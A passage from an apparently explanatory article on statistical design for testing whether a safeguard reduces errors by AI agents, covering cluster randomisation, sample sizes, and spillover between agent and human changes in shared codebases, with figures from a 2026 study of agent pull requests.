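The formula assumes that records go wrong independently. Records in the same database share the same agent, staff and customers, so their errors cluster. If the owner checked 9,400 records from one protected database and 9,400 from one unprotected database, the result would show which database had fewer errors, but not whether the safeguard was the reason.

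One can tell by randomly assigning whole databases to two groups, one with the safeguard and one without. Suppose the error rate typically varies between databases by 0.2 percentage points without the safeguard and by 0.1 points with it.

| Records checked per database | Databases needed per group | Records checked per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 |
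| All 100,000 | 7 | 700,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low, because the formula is less accurate for such small groups. Adding databases helps much more than checking more records in each one, and no amount of checking makes up for having only two or three databases.

A company with a single database can instead switch the safeguard on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the new errors. If staff audit 200 edits a day, auditing 9,400 edits under each condition takes 47 days with the safeguard on and 47 with it off. The comparison works only if errors from one week don't cause errors in the next, and it needs more days if error rates vary from week to week.

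### When agents and people share a codebase

Assigning some changes to an agent and others to a person can make the comparison misleading, because each affects the other's work. Suppose an agent tangles a project's billing code so badly that every later change takes two hours longer. Comparing agent and human changes in that project would not reveal the delay, because it affects both equally.

Such *spillover* may help explain why studies of single changes look more favourable to agents than studies of whole projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all from projects that contained agent code, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. No agent's code needed more follow-up changes per line than human code. Projects reversed 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. But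 if the agents had made a whole project harder to maintain, the human changes to that project would have fared worse too.

The measure of follow-up work also tends to make large pull requests look good, because it divides the number of later commits to a request's most-changed file by the number of changed lines in the whole request. Claude Code's requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's. But Claude Code's requests were also about ten times as long, and the difference was negligible before dividing by size.

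Comparing whole projects includes the spillover within each one, but it requires projects that agents haven't touched, which are becoming harder to find. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 28.66% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

Errors can also spill over from one system to another. Suppose an agent adds 5 errors a day to one database, and a second database without an agent copies one of them each day. The difference between the two is 4 errors a day, although the agent causes 6 in total. An owner who assigns systems at random should therefore keep databases that exchange records in the same group, and do the same for projects that share code.
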